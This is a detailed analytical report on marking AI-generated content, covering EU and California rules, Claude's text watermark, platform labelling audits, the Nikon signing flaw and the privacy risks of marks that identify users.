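None of these experiments measured how often real users try to remove or forge a mark, which greatly affects what a detection rate means. Suppose an AI service releases 10,000 marked pictures, and users try to remove the mark from 100 of them, with the 89% success rate of the competition's best teams. The other 9,900 go through only ordinary handling, and the detector finds 99.98% of them. It would then find 9,909 of the 10,000 pictures, or about 99%, but only 11 of the 100 whose marks users tried to remove.

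## How AI marks have fared in use

A watermark that survives nearly all ordinary handling is still useless if the AI company never adds it or nobody checks for it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI companies to add a mark since 2 August 2026. Checking is mostly up to social media platforms, which have done badly in tests so far.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) requires *providers*, the companies that put generative AI systems on the EU market, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that the content is AI-generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking cost into account. A separate duty requires *deployers*, the organisations that use AI systems, to visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters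 of public interest that no editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for.

Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Providers that don't comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, as Jarovsky points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

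The law exempts AI tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) also exempt captions and other short outputs, source code and AI translations, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. The guidelines came out on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty began.

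Enforcement has barely started. Poland's AI office, which began work on 28 October, was the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The EU was still writing common technical standards for marking and detection when the December deadline passed.

### The Code of Practice

The law does not name any particular marking method, but a voluntary code written by independent experts does. The Commission released it in June (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to the Commission, companies that sign can rely on the code's measures to show that they comply with the law, while others must convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

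The central requirement of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is two layers of marking.

| Content | Signed record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Required | Required |
| Text inside a file, such as a PDF | Required | Required, unless very short |
| Free-form text over 200 tokens | Not possible | Required |

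The Code calls for two layers on the grounds that no single technique yet meets all four legal requirements, which fits the laboratory evidence. A company may use just one layer if it can prove that one works as well as two. Fingerprint matching and logs of past output are optional, and the Code does not accept them as sufficient by themselves.

Companies must test their marks against ordinary changes such as compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, and paraphrasing. They must also assess deliberate removal and copying. But the Code sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false positive rate. Until there are recognised benchmarks, companies test against their own. This is a weakness because results can depend on who runs the test. InvisMark, for example, did far better in its designers' test than in Google's.

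Under the Code, companies' terms of use should also ban the deliberate removal of signed records, though for open-source systems a note in the documentation is enough. A contract term is much milder than the "horrific penalties" Dennett wanted for disabling watermarks.

Each company must offer a free way to detect its marks, open to everyone if the general public may see the content. Small providers may charge heavy users. If a company replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise the old marks. If it shuts the detector down without a replacement, it must give the detector to the authorities. These rules let people keep checking old pictures, but they also mean that a company cannot simply abandon a watermark that somebody has learned to forge.

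Public detectors help attackers too. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to the public. The Code encourages limits on how often each person can use a detector, but leaves most of the security design to the company.

A person with an unfamiliar picture also does not know whose detector to try. Signatories therefore have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They can adopt a standard way of passing queries between detectors, build a shared detector, or mark the content with a publicly readable "signpost" that points to the right detector. A signpost would probably be easier to find and remove than the watermark itself, so a person who finds no signpost should still check for a watermark.

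About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November, 266 had signed, 103 of them the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, according to the European Commission. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers include a central bank, the National Bank of Romania.

### Claude's text watermark

To meet the EU rule, Anthropic adds a watermark based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text to Claude's text, and Content Credentials to supported files that Claude creates, such as PNG and JPEG images. The watermark changes how Claude chooses words. Anthropic applies it worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

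By early December, Anthropic listed 19 models with the text watermark, including several from before August (*How Claude marks AI-generated content*). Some developer settings can leave text from six of the older models without a reliable mark.

The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* notes that users see no label and cannot turn the watermark off. In both respects the watermark resembles printer tracking dots. But printer owners knew nothing about the dots for over a decade, while Anthropic announced its watermark on a help page and explained the method publicly in August. Anthropic says the watermark contains nothing about the user.

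One early worry was that people's own writing would end up with an AI mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy, translate or format a human draft could leave an AI signature in it. Anthropic replied two days later that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses. A lightly proofread text may have too few of those words for anyone to detect the mark, but a translation carries it throughout.

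The green-list arithmetic from earlier gives a rough idea of the difference between changing a few words and translating a whole text, although Claude uses another method. Suppose a press release has 800 tokens, and 80% of the model's tokens are green, compared with half of the writer's. The usual threshold for detection is 4 standard deviations above chance. If the model changes 20 tokens, the text should have about 406 green tokens instead of 400, which is 0.4 standard deviations above chance. If the model translates the whole text, the result is about 17 standard deviations above chance.

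The worry is therefore largely unfounded for proofreading but justified for translation. If someone writes in French and publishes Claude's English version, the text will be strongly marked even though all the ideas are their own. The EU guidelines exempt translations, so Anthropic is marking more than the law requires in this case.

Other critics said that the watermark must make Claude's writing worse because it influences the choice of words. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the Code starts at 200 tokens, or about 150 words (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Anthropic found no effect in its own tests. It also cites an experiment in which Google served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

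All of these replies come from people with a stake in watermarking. Still, the Google experiment used ratings from real users, and the watermark's design leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged on average, so the complaint about quality is probably wrong for texts of normal length.

### What a mark on text can prove

Anthropic acknowledges that a detected watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. The company also says that a missing watermark proves little, because the passage may be too short, somebody may have rewritten it, or another company's model may have produced it.

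Most people cannot yet use text detection. In early December it was in private preview, open to selected businesses and to organisations such as regulators, media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions. The Code permits this restriction because text watermarks are less reliable, but only until better methods become standard.

The restriction protects the public from misleading results, but it could be unfair in a dispute. A university might get access and find a watermark in an essay, while the student who wrote it could not repeat the test. The Code helps a little, since anyone with access can download a signed result that shows exactly what text was checked and when. The student could at least confirm what the university had tested.

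Anyone can use Anthropic's free checker to look for a Content Credential in a file, but converting the file or taking a screenshot can remove it. Anthropic describes no watermark in the pixels of Claude's pictures, so they seem to have one layer of marking, while the Code normally expects two. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* also says the policy is narrower than suggested by coverage that calls it a broad milestone for AI transparency. The policy includes no audio or video marking because Claude does not natively generate either.

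The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, objects that text watermarks solve the wrong provenance problem. Anthropic's list of limits partly supports that objection. A journal editor needs to know whether the data are real, whether the references exist and who is responsible for the claims. A watermark shows none of this, and checking for one may flag an honest researcher who had AI translate a paper but miss invented data in a paper typed by hand. Watermarks are more useful where the wording itself matters, as in a school essay, or for keeping AI text out of training data.

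Outsiders can check pictures from some other companies more easily. Anyone can ask Google's Gemini whether an image or video has Google's SynthID watermark, according to EBU Spotlight, a verification site from the European Broadcasting Union. OpenAI has also adopted SynthID and released its own checker, which handled still images and audio but not video. Sharing a watermark makes checking simpler, but a method that removes it might then work on both companies' pictures.

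### What platforms do with marked files

Few people will upload a picture to a checker before believing it, so most depend on platforms to read the mark and show a label. Journalists have tested several times whether platforms do this.

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, 2025 | 1 fake video on 8 platforms | 1 platform told users |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 labelled (33%) |
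| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos on 5 platforms | 14% labelled on Instagram, 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |

Only YouTube passed the test in The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, and its notice was hard to find, according to the summary in *Platform Transparency Falters*. One video is not enough to rank platforms, but the larger audits found the same general problem.

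Indicator, a publication about digital deception, audited Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube by posting AI-generated images and videos on them. Pinterest was the best at labelling images in the first audit, but it labelled only 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. The only videos TikTok labelled were those made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

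In the second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, every platform except Instagram had improved. YouTube labelled about half of the test material and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The results depended on the generator, the platform and even the device used for the upload.

Much of the failure occurred because the generators and platforms were using different formats, as the International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for news media, explains in *AI disclosure on social media*. OpenAI and Google put their declaration in a signed C2PA record, but used different versions of the standard. Meta used an ordinary metadata tag.

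| Generator | LinkedIn | Pinterest | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (signed record) | Labelled | Labelled | Apparently did not read it |
| Google (more complex signed record) | Labelled | Missed | Apparently did not read it |
| Meta (ordinary tag) | Missed | Labelled | Labelled some |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two of the three generators, which probably explains why both scored 67%. These marks failed without anyone attacking them, because the platforms were not looking for them in the right place.

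IPTC recommends that generators use both formats. Doing so would get more pictures labelled quickly, but the ordinary tag is unsigned, so anyone can add it to a real photograph or delete it from a fake one. Young and colleagues warn that platforms which display unsigned metadata may end up showing manipulated information. The tag is a sensible stopgap for honest users, but it isn't reliable enough to tell readers that a picture is definitely fake.

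The audits measured the labels users saw, so they cannot show how often platforms deleted the records. A platform may keep a record and ignore it, or read it without telling anyone. Andy Parsons, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. The second audit covered only three companies' generators, and both audits predate the EU duty.

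The EU duty may not improve the results much, because it requires AI companies to mark content but does not require platforms to look for the marks. The Code only encourages platforms to preserve signed records. California, by contrast, will require large platforms from January 2027 to detect provenance data that follows widely used standards, keep it where technically feasible, and show users when it reliably indicates AI content, according to Young and colleagues. Repeating the audits after that date would be a good test of whether regulation works better than voluntary promises.

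### The camera that signed a fake

A signed record can also fail at the moment of signing. On 27 August 2025, Nikon added an authenticity service to its Z6III camera so that it could sign photographs as it took them (Nikon, 2025). Early in September a user, Adam Horshack, showed that a flaw in the camera let him bypass the authenticity check (heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*). Nikon suspended the service and said it was working on a fix (RedShark News' *Nikon suspends C2PA on Z6 III*).

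The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, the digital credentials that let a camera sign pictures, but cameras that already had one could still sign. Horshack later obtained a valid Nikon signature for an entirely AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane (PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, 2025). Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued (Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*).

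Horshack got a genuine camera to sign a picture it had not taken, and a checker correctly reported that the signature was valid. The cryptography worked, but the camera issued a signature it should not have, as if a banknote printer had printed real notes for someone not entitled to them. Better paper or ink would not help a shopkeeper spot those notes.

The proofs described earlier assume that owners protect their signing keys. The Nikon case shows that the device holding the key must also reject content it should not sign. One enthusiast using cameras on general sale found the flaw within weeks of the launch. Young and colleagues distrust records from conventional offline cameras. They want certificates to reflect how secure a device is, which version 2.3 of the C2PA standard allows, and they want platforms to distinguish secure records from insecure ones.

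### Recovering from a breach

Other checking sites continued to accept the false images after the certificates were revoked, according to heise online's *Photo news*. A revoked certificate is harmless only if the checking software has a record of the revocation. Young and colleagues likewise say that operators must update their lists of trusted signers after incidents.

A central bank whose notes have become easy to copy faces a different set of problems.

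| | Central bank | Certificate issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Main response | Issue a new design | Revoke certificates, fix the flaw and issue new ones |
| Speed | Years | Days or weeks, if checking tools cooperate |
| Who must adapt | The public, shops and makers of cash machines | Camera owners and operators of checking tools |
| Earlier genuine items | Usually remain valid | May lose their credibility |
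| Existing fakes | Banks remove them as they find them | Copies can stay online indefinitely |

A certificate issuer can act much faster than a central bank. Nikon could revoke all its certificates at once, whereas Canada's central bank took years to replace its vulnerable notes, and counterfeiters kept copying the old designs after new ones appeared.

Rejecting false images because of their certificates also hurts honest photographers, since a checking tool then has reason to reject genuine photographs with the same certificates. An issuer might usually limit the damage by continuing to trust pictures signed before the flaw appeared, but the Z6III's service was only days old when Horshack found the flaw. A bank can examine each suspicious note and still honour the genuine ones, but with the camera, the evidence was the signature, which looked the same on true and false pictures.

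Central banks also have an advantage in removing fakes, because most banknotes eventually return to a bank and can be checked by a sorting machine. A false photograph may never pass through Nikon or any other checkpoint again, so quick updates to the checking tools matter more, and Nikon does not control those tools.

### Generators that add no mark

All of these rules and repairs concern content that somebody marked. People can also run AI models on their own computers, without going through a company. The owner controls the software, so they can turn off a watermark that a separate program adds after the model produces its output. Young and colleagues expect more content to come from local devices, where marking is hard to secure and easy to hack.

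Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers open-source AI systems but not open-source components, such as a model that is not itself a complete system, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. A company that builds an image app from such a model must therefore mark the app's pictures, but the group that released the model does not have to. The Code encourages but does not require model developers to build watermarks into the model itself, which would help the app company comply.

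Signatures made on a user's own computer are also weaker, because the signing key is hard to keep secret from that user. The Code acknowledges that handling keys securely may be impossible there.

From January 2027, California will bar websites that host generative AI systems from knowingly offering any that do not add durable marks. This could make unmarked generators harder for casual users to find. But the law cannot remove copies that people already have, and websites elsewhere may continue to offer unmarked generators.

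### Whether partial marking is worth having

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, whose staff decoded the Xerox dots, has argued since 2024 that watermarking will not curb disinformation, mainly because people who set out to deceive can remove the mark or use a generator that never added one. Honest users would then do most of the marking. The evidence since then mostly supports this argument for determined deceivers. The best teams in the 2024 competition removed most watermarks, and a deceiver who uses a generator without watermarking has nothing to remove. A deceiver can also put a false caption on a real photograph, which no AI mark would reveal.

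Most people who misuse AI tools probably won't try hard to remove a watermark. Someone who makes a fake picture of a neighbour on a popular app may not know about the watermark, let alone how to remove it. Young and colleagues similarly expect combined marks to help against hobbyists and other unsophisticated users, but they expect advanced attackers such as states to defeat all the methods. Central banks accepted the same limitation when they put currency detection into copiers and image software.

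How much a partial barrier achieves depends on several rates that multiply together. As an illustration, suppose that 70% of the AI pictures on a platform come from generators that mark them, 98% of those marks survive the upload, and the platform recognises and displays half of the surviving marks. The share of AI pictures with a label is then

0.70 × 0.98 × 0.50 ≈ 34%.

A watermark that always survived would raise this figure only to 35%. If the platform instead displayed 95% of the surviving marks, the figure would be about 65%, and the main remaining limit would be generators that don't mark their output. The audits suggest that platforms' failure to display marks is currently the biggest problem, so better labelling would probably achieve more than a stronger watermark.

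The 34% is an average over all AI pictures, and the share would be lower for deceptive ones because deceivers have more reason to avoid marks. Honest users may also have a reason to avoid them. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, quoted in Politico and summarised by Uuk, points to evidence that engagement with media drops significantly once people know that AI made it. This conflicts with the experiment described earlier, in which a plain AI label hardly changed people's intention to engage. If Pasquarelli is right, marketers and influencers could start to prefer tools that don't mark their output, without intending to deceive anyone about the facts.

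US counterfeiters switched from older kinds of forgery to home printing, while the total value of fake notes passed stayed about the same. Casual misuse of AI could likewise move from marked generators to unmarked ones as the unmarked ones become easier to use. The case for partial marking as a deterrent depends on how many people give up when their tool adds a mark and how many find another tool, which nobody has yet measured.

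## What AI marks can reveal about the people who use them

A watermark that survives cropping and compression carries the information its issuer put in it to everyone who receives the picture. This matters little for privacy if the watermark shows only that an AI system made the picture, but if it contains an account number, the user has in effect signed the picture, perhaps without knowing it. There seems to be no published case of an AI mark identifying anyone, so the evidence comes from specifications, company statements, laws and analyses of what could go wrong.

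### How many bits it takes to name somebody

One bit has two values, enough for "AI" or "not AI". Each extra bit doubles the number of values, so *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ things. With 33 bits, a company could give every living person a different number, since 2³³ ≈ 8.6 billion.

| What the mark identifies | Number of possibilities | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI or not | 2 | 1 |
| One of the 19 Claude models with a text watermark | 19 | 5 |
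| One of 1,000 AI companies | 1,000 | 10 |
| One account at a service with 100 million users | 100 million | 27 |
| Any person alive | about 8.3 billion | 33 |
| Any person alive, and the minute within a century | about 4 × 10¹⁷ | 59 |

Several of the image watermarks described earlier have room for the data in the last row. SynthID-O holds 136 bits, and even the damaged watermark in Collomosse and Parsons's example kept 72 usable bits. So a watermark's small payload doesn't protect the user. But capacity doesn't show what a company puts in the mark, so outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company says.

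A watermark with no payload can also identify users if the provider gives each user a separate key. The provider can then find out who generated a text by checking which key matches its watermark.

### Marks that name only the company

Anthropic says Claude's text watermark contains nothing about the user, their organisation or their chats, so it is among the least harmful of these marks. The Content Credentials on Claude's files likewise show only that Claude was involved.

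The text watermark still identifies the company, because the pattern fits only Anthropic's key, so an investigator knows which company to ask for account records. Anthropic's assurance covers the watermark, not a provider's ordinary records. If a provider keeps searchable logs of its output, which the EU Code makes optional, somebody with access could look up a passage with or without a watermark, but the watermark shows which company's logs to search.

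Anthropic lists law enforcement among the groups eligible to use its text detector. Police with access could therefore test an anonymous letter for the watermark, while its writer might have no way to run the same test before sending it. A match alone would only narrow the search to people who use Claude or who received text from someone who does.

Even a mark that records only whether AI was used, a single bit, can be sensitive. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) follows an earlier article in which its writer, Mike Masnick, worried about people writing in a second language and some disabled people, who have good reasons to use AI. A label showing that they used it puts them in the same category as cheats. The label doesn't identify them to a stranger, but a teacher or employer reading the text already knows who wrote it.

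### Watermarks that number the users

A provider can also give each account its own mark. *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposes assigning every new user a different string of bits and hiding it in every picture that user generates. To trace a picture, the provider reads the hidden string and finds the account whose string is most similar. Knowing that a picture came from AI does not show who made it, and the researchers want providers to be able to identify users so they can ban repeat offenders and help police investigate cases such as political deepfakes.

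With more users, an unmarked picture is more likely to match somebody's string by chance. The system would then attribute an ordinary photograph to a stranger's account. Suppose each user's string has 64 bits and the detector accepts a match on at least 58 of them. Reading an unmarked picture should give a random string, which has about a 1 in 220 billion chance of matching a particular user's. With 100 million users, the chance of matching at least one of them is about 1 in 2,200.

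Shorter strings would not work. If the strings had 32 bits and the detector accepted a match on 29 of them, an unmarked picture would match about 130 of the 100 million users by chance. Twenty-seven bits are enough to give each account its own number, but the provider needs many more to tell those numbers apart when some bits are damaged.

The provider could also blame the wrong customer for a marked picture. Suppose two customers' strings differ in 16 of their 64 bits. If the detector misreads 7 bits, the result will differ from the right customer's string in 7 bits and from the other customer's in at least 9, so the provider can still identify the right customer. If it misreads 8, the result could be equally close to both strings. Jiang and colleagues therefore choose each new string to be as different as possible from all the existing ones.

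In tests, attribution of unaltered pictures was close to perfect, even for a service with 100 million users, and it stayed highly accurate after common changes such as JPEG compression. An attacker who could query the detector only a limited number of times had to spoil the picture to avoid attribution. But attackers who have a copy of the decoder can still defeat the underlying watermarks.

This accuracy makes the design risky for honest users. The same database can be used to identify a propagandist or someone who made a rude cartoon of a minister, and nothing in the mathematics limits who may search it. Forgery also becomes more harmful. Earlier tests showed that some watermarks can be forged from one marked picture. A forger can use a mark that shows only "AI" to discredit a real photograph, but could use an account-level mark to make an abusive picture appear to come from a particular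 customer.

Companies do not seem to have started out with watermarks that could identify users. According to Jiang and colleagues, deployed systems put the same watermark on all of a service's output. A company could switch to a different mark for each user without visibly changing its pictures, so the public has to take its word for what the mark contains until someone outside the company can check.

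### Devices and names in signed records

Signed records are easier to inspect but can hold far more information. The tool that makes a C2PA record signs it with a certificate, which is evidence of which tool made the record (LF Decentralized Trust, 2025).

The certificate can be revealing even if it contains no name. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, points out that the issuer can always recognise a certificate it gave to a particular user or device. If a camera uses the same certificate for every picture, anyone who has two of the pictures can tell that they came from the same source. One signed picture with the photographer's name on it could then identify the rest. The serial number in a printer's dots links printed pages in the same way.

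C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* refers people who want to include an identity to specifications from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). Some editing programs already let users add their identity to a file. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap* describes a demonstration of this feature in Adobe Premiere.

People can have good reason to want a mark that identifies them. A photographer may want credit, and a newsroom may want to show that a video with its logo really is its own. The Content Authenticity Initiative argues that restoring trust online requires letting creators prove who they are and letting audiences judge the proof. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* examines ways of connecting commercial and government identity systems to C2PA's provenance records, which would strengthen that proof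 but also expose more about the people identified.

C2PA's general answer to privacy worries is that participation is voluntary. C2PA (2025) says its standard is meant for "global, opt-in, adoption" while meeting privacy requirements and taking account of human rights. An older version of the specification aimed to let people control information about their identity, what they view and what a record contains. C2PA has also assessed possible harms to groups such as citizen journalists and human rights defenders.

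However, "opt-in" can mean several things. A software company may opt in to the standard and then turn the records on for all its customers. A customer may opt in because a distributor insists. And if platforms start to favour files with a verified origin, which Paquin thinks could happen soon, fewer people may see or believe the work of those who leave the records off.

### Seven constructed scenarios

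WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, gives the most detailed account of how this could go wrong. Its *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (2025) describes the group taking part in C2PA to build human rights into the standard.

In July 2026 the group launched WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, with Jacobo Castellanos as lead author. According to WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026), about thirty experts reviewed it. It describes seven scenarios and three routes to harm: governments misusing rules, powerful actors capturing the system's architecture, and companies implementing it badly. WITNESS constructed the scenarios rather than drawing them from observed cases, so they show how people could be harmed but not how often this would happen.

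Techdirt quotes a scenario in which a documentary filmmaker's distributors require her to use C2PA software. She gives her name, email address and country when she installs it. By default, the program attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that turns this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She later films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and sends the clip to a press freedom group abroad, intending to remain anonymous, but the file contains her name.

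Nobody in this story breaks the cryptography or acts maliciously until the clip reaches the wrong person. The story depends on a bad default, but it isn't evidence that any real program has one. Premiere's feature, as demonstrated, lets the user add an identity. But the mistake is plausible, since many people don't know how much information their photographs already carry.

WITNESS also worries about what someone can learn from many files together. Locations, times and device details that reveal little in one file can, when combined, map a photographer's movements over several months. Such clues also quickly narrow down who the photographer could be. Suppose the pictures suggest that the photographer lives in a city of a million people. If one resident in 1,000 uses that camera model, 1,000 candidates remain. If one in 500 of those was at a particular demonstration, only two remain. This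 example treats the clues as independent, which real clues are not, but it also uses only three clues, and months of pictures would provide many more.

In another scenario, a human rights organisation removes identifying details from footage of war crimes but leaves the signature of its editing tool. In places where its staff are safer, the organisation has published files made with the same tool under its own name. A hostile state matches the signatures and identifies the organisation as the source of the footage, because the tool has very few users in the region and the organisation is known to work there.

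Signing or checking a file can also create a log. A signing program may contact a server to get a trusted timestamp or check that its certificate is still valid, and the server can record the device, place and time. A program that checks the file may also contact a server, and that server can record who looked at what. How much gets logged depends on the implementation. WITNESS says that the C2PA specifications require no consent or notice for this logging and offer no way to opt out, which is hard to reconcile with the design goal of letting people control information about what they view.

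The fourth risk is a law that requires people to identify themselves. For example, a government could make journalists register with a national authority before their work may carry verified credentials. According to WITNESS, this would need no change to the C2PA specifications, and the infrastructure could not distinguish it from a legitimate use of identity. The group thinks the more likely danger in the near term may be a well-meaning regulator who makes the credentials compulsory without understanding what they can expose.

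Europol came to use printer dots for more than forged money. This doesn't prove that governments will expand their use of AI marks in the same way, but it is a reason to take this last scenario seriously.

### The ACLU's objection to trusted tools

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is more hostile to the whole idea. Gillmor and Stanley (2024), in *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation*, argue that signed records could create a technically enforced oligopoly over journalism. If a young programmer writes an image editor at home, a newspaper has no easy way to know whether to trust the program's signature. The newspaper would trust only large companies such as Adobe, Microsoft and Apple, and treat everything else as suspect.

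Somebody who films police violence may want to hear the police account before revealing that a recording exists. If the only trusted editing tools run on the servers of a company that regularly complies with police requests, the police may get the recording first. Viewers might also dismiss videos of abuse as unverified if the people who filmed them can't afford the latest cameras.

The privacy argument is strong for editing on a company's servers but much weaker for software that runs entirely on the user's own computer, and C2PA does not require cloud editing. The oligopoly argument has held up better. C2PA now recommends that tools sign with certificates issued through its own conformance programme, so someone does decide which tools are recognised. The Nikon case showed that there is a good reason for the programme.

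Gillmor and Stanley would rather invest in public education and let people judge pictures as they always have, by asking who posted them, when, and why. This avoids the privacy risk, but it does little to help a human rights group whose real footage a government dismisses as fake. That problem led WITNESS to support provenance tools.

### What the protections cost

Engineers have several ways to reduce these risks, and each hides something different.

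| Protection | What it hides | What stays exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional identity fields | The creator's name | The tool or device certificate | The creator cannot prove authorship |
| Redaction | Chosen details in the record | The certificate, and any earlier copies | Viewers see less of the file's history |
| A new certificate for each image | The connection between two pictures, from viewers | Each picture's source, to the issuer | The issuer must supply a huge number of certificates |
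| Checking on the user's own device | What the viewer checked | Everything in the record | The device's lists can be out of date |
| Proofs that reveal only chosen facts | The signer, from viewers and the issuer | Whatever the signer chooses to prove | Existing checking software cannot read them |

Making fields optional is the easiest protection, but its effectiveness depends on the default. The filmmaker in the WITNESS scenario didn't know that including a name was optional. A program that left the name out unless the user added it, and showed the record's contents before each export, would have prevented the leak and required only one extra click.

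*Redaction* removes a statement from a C2PA record without making the rest unusable. It does not remove the signer's certificate, which Paquin calls an unavoidable way of linking files under the current standard. The editor also has to notice the sensitive detail before the file is shared.

Google took a third approach when it added C2PA support to the Pixel 10 phone in September 2025, as a report criticising the standard's effect on privacy was making news (Goldman (2025), in *Big Tech’s standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line*). According to Paquin, the phone uses a new certificate for each signature, so a viewer cannot tell from the certificates that two pictures came from the same phone. The issuer still can, so this method protects a photographer from strangers who collect pictures, but not from a government that can compel the issuer to disclose which pictures share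 a phone. If a million people each took 1,000 pictures a year, the issuer would have to supply a billion certificates a year.

*Checking on the device* prevents a server's operator from learning what somebody looked at. The device needs a recent list of revoked certificates, or it may accept pictures like those from the compromised Nikon cameras. If it regularly downloads the whole list instead of querying the server about each picture, the operator learns only that somebody updated a list. On-device checking works less well for watermarks, because attackers would then have the detector too.

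The strongest protection is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets somebody prove a fact about data without revealing the data. Paquin's example is a photographer who documents human rights abuses for a news agency. The photographer wants viewers to know that a picture came from someone in the agency's network, but the agency does not want to be able to identify that person, in case a court or government demands the name. A proof attached to the picture could show that nobody had changed it and that the signer had a valid certificate from a trusted authority, without revealing which certificate.

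Paquin has built prototypes of this and of another kind of signature that reveals only selected facts. The first works with the certificates that cameras already use, but current C2PA checkers would need changes to read the result. The second would need changes to the C2PA standard itself. Hiding the certificate also makes it harder to recover from a breach. If an authority revokes a certificate after the photographer makes the proof, a viewer who can't see the certificate can't easily tell whether the revocation applies to this picture.

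### Apple's anonymous signature

Apple chose a different compromise with Reference Image, an optional camera mode that it introduced with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Apple (2026) says that approaches based on C2PA can put photographers who work in dangerous places at risk by tying a picture to a device or a person.

*Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains how the feature works. Gregory has worked on such tools at WITNESS for over a decade, and Apple briefed him before the launch. The camera sensor signs its raw data with its own key, and the result stays on the phone as a "digital negative". If the user decides to develop it, the phone sends the negative to Apple's servers. The servers check the sensor's signature, turn the data into a viewable picture and sign it with an Apple signature that is the same on every Reference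 Image. A viewer therefore learns that a real iPhone took the picture, but not which one.

Descriptions of Apple's system differ on whether photos from the same sensor can be linked. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple as saying it wanted to avoid "even implicit public association" between such photos. *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026) says the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone. Both could be right if Apple's system can link the photos but the public cannot. Apple also says it can revoke every photo from one sensor, which requires some way to identify them.

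Trust therefore moves from the photographer's certificate to Apple's servers. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers questioned how far the anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Apple responds to such concerns by letting experts inspect the software that develops the pictures. Inspection is better than a promise alone and partly answers the ACLU's fear of sending sensitive recordings to a company, but the photographer still can't get a Reference Image without Apple.

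The picture's record also gives an earliest and a latest time of capture. The phone collects a new timestamp every 15 minutes on average, so this window can be short enough to help place someone at an event. The system does not use location. The negative on the phone has signatures specific to that device, and it stays among the deleted photos for 30 days after development. Anyone who seized the phone in that time might be able to connect it to a published picture.

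The Reference Image also shows everything the sensor captured, including whatever the user removed from the ordinary version. A photographer who blurs a protester's face and then shares the Reference Image as proof would reveal the face. Gregory describes this as how the feature is meant to work, and it does help prove what happened. But it can be a serious problem for the people in the picture, who aren't protected by the photographer's own anonymity.

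### Rules in California, China and India

It was long unclear to printer owners whether anyone would tell them about the mark, who could read it, what connected it to their name, and what legal process was needed to make that connection. Three laws on AI labelling address some of these questions.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, requires large providers to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The act classes provenance data as *personal provenance data* if someone could reasonably associate it with a particular user, and as *system provenance data* otherwise. The provider's free public detector must show system provenance data and withhold personal provenance data. The provider may not retain any personal provenance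 data found in files that people submit to the detector.

That is a safeguard against strangers, and printers never had anything like it. But it limits only the detector, and a provider could still record which account received each unique identifier. The mark would then lead to a name without containing one, as a printer's serial number did.

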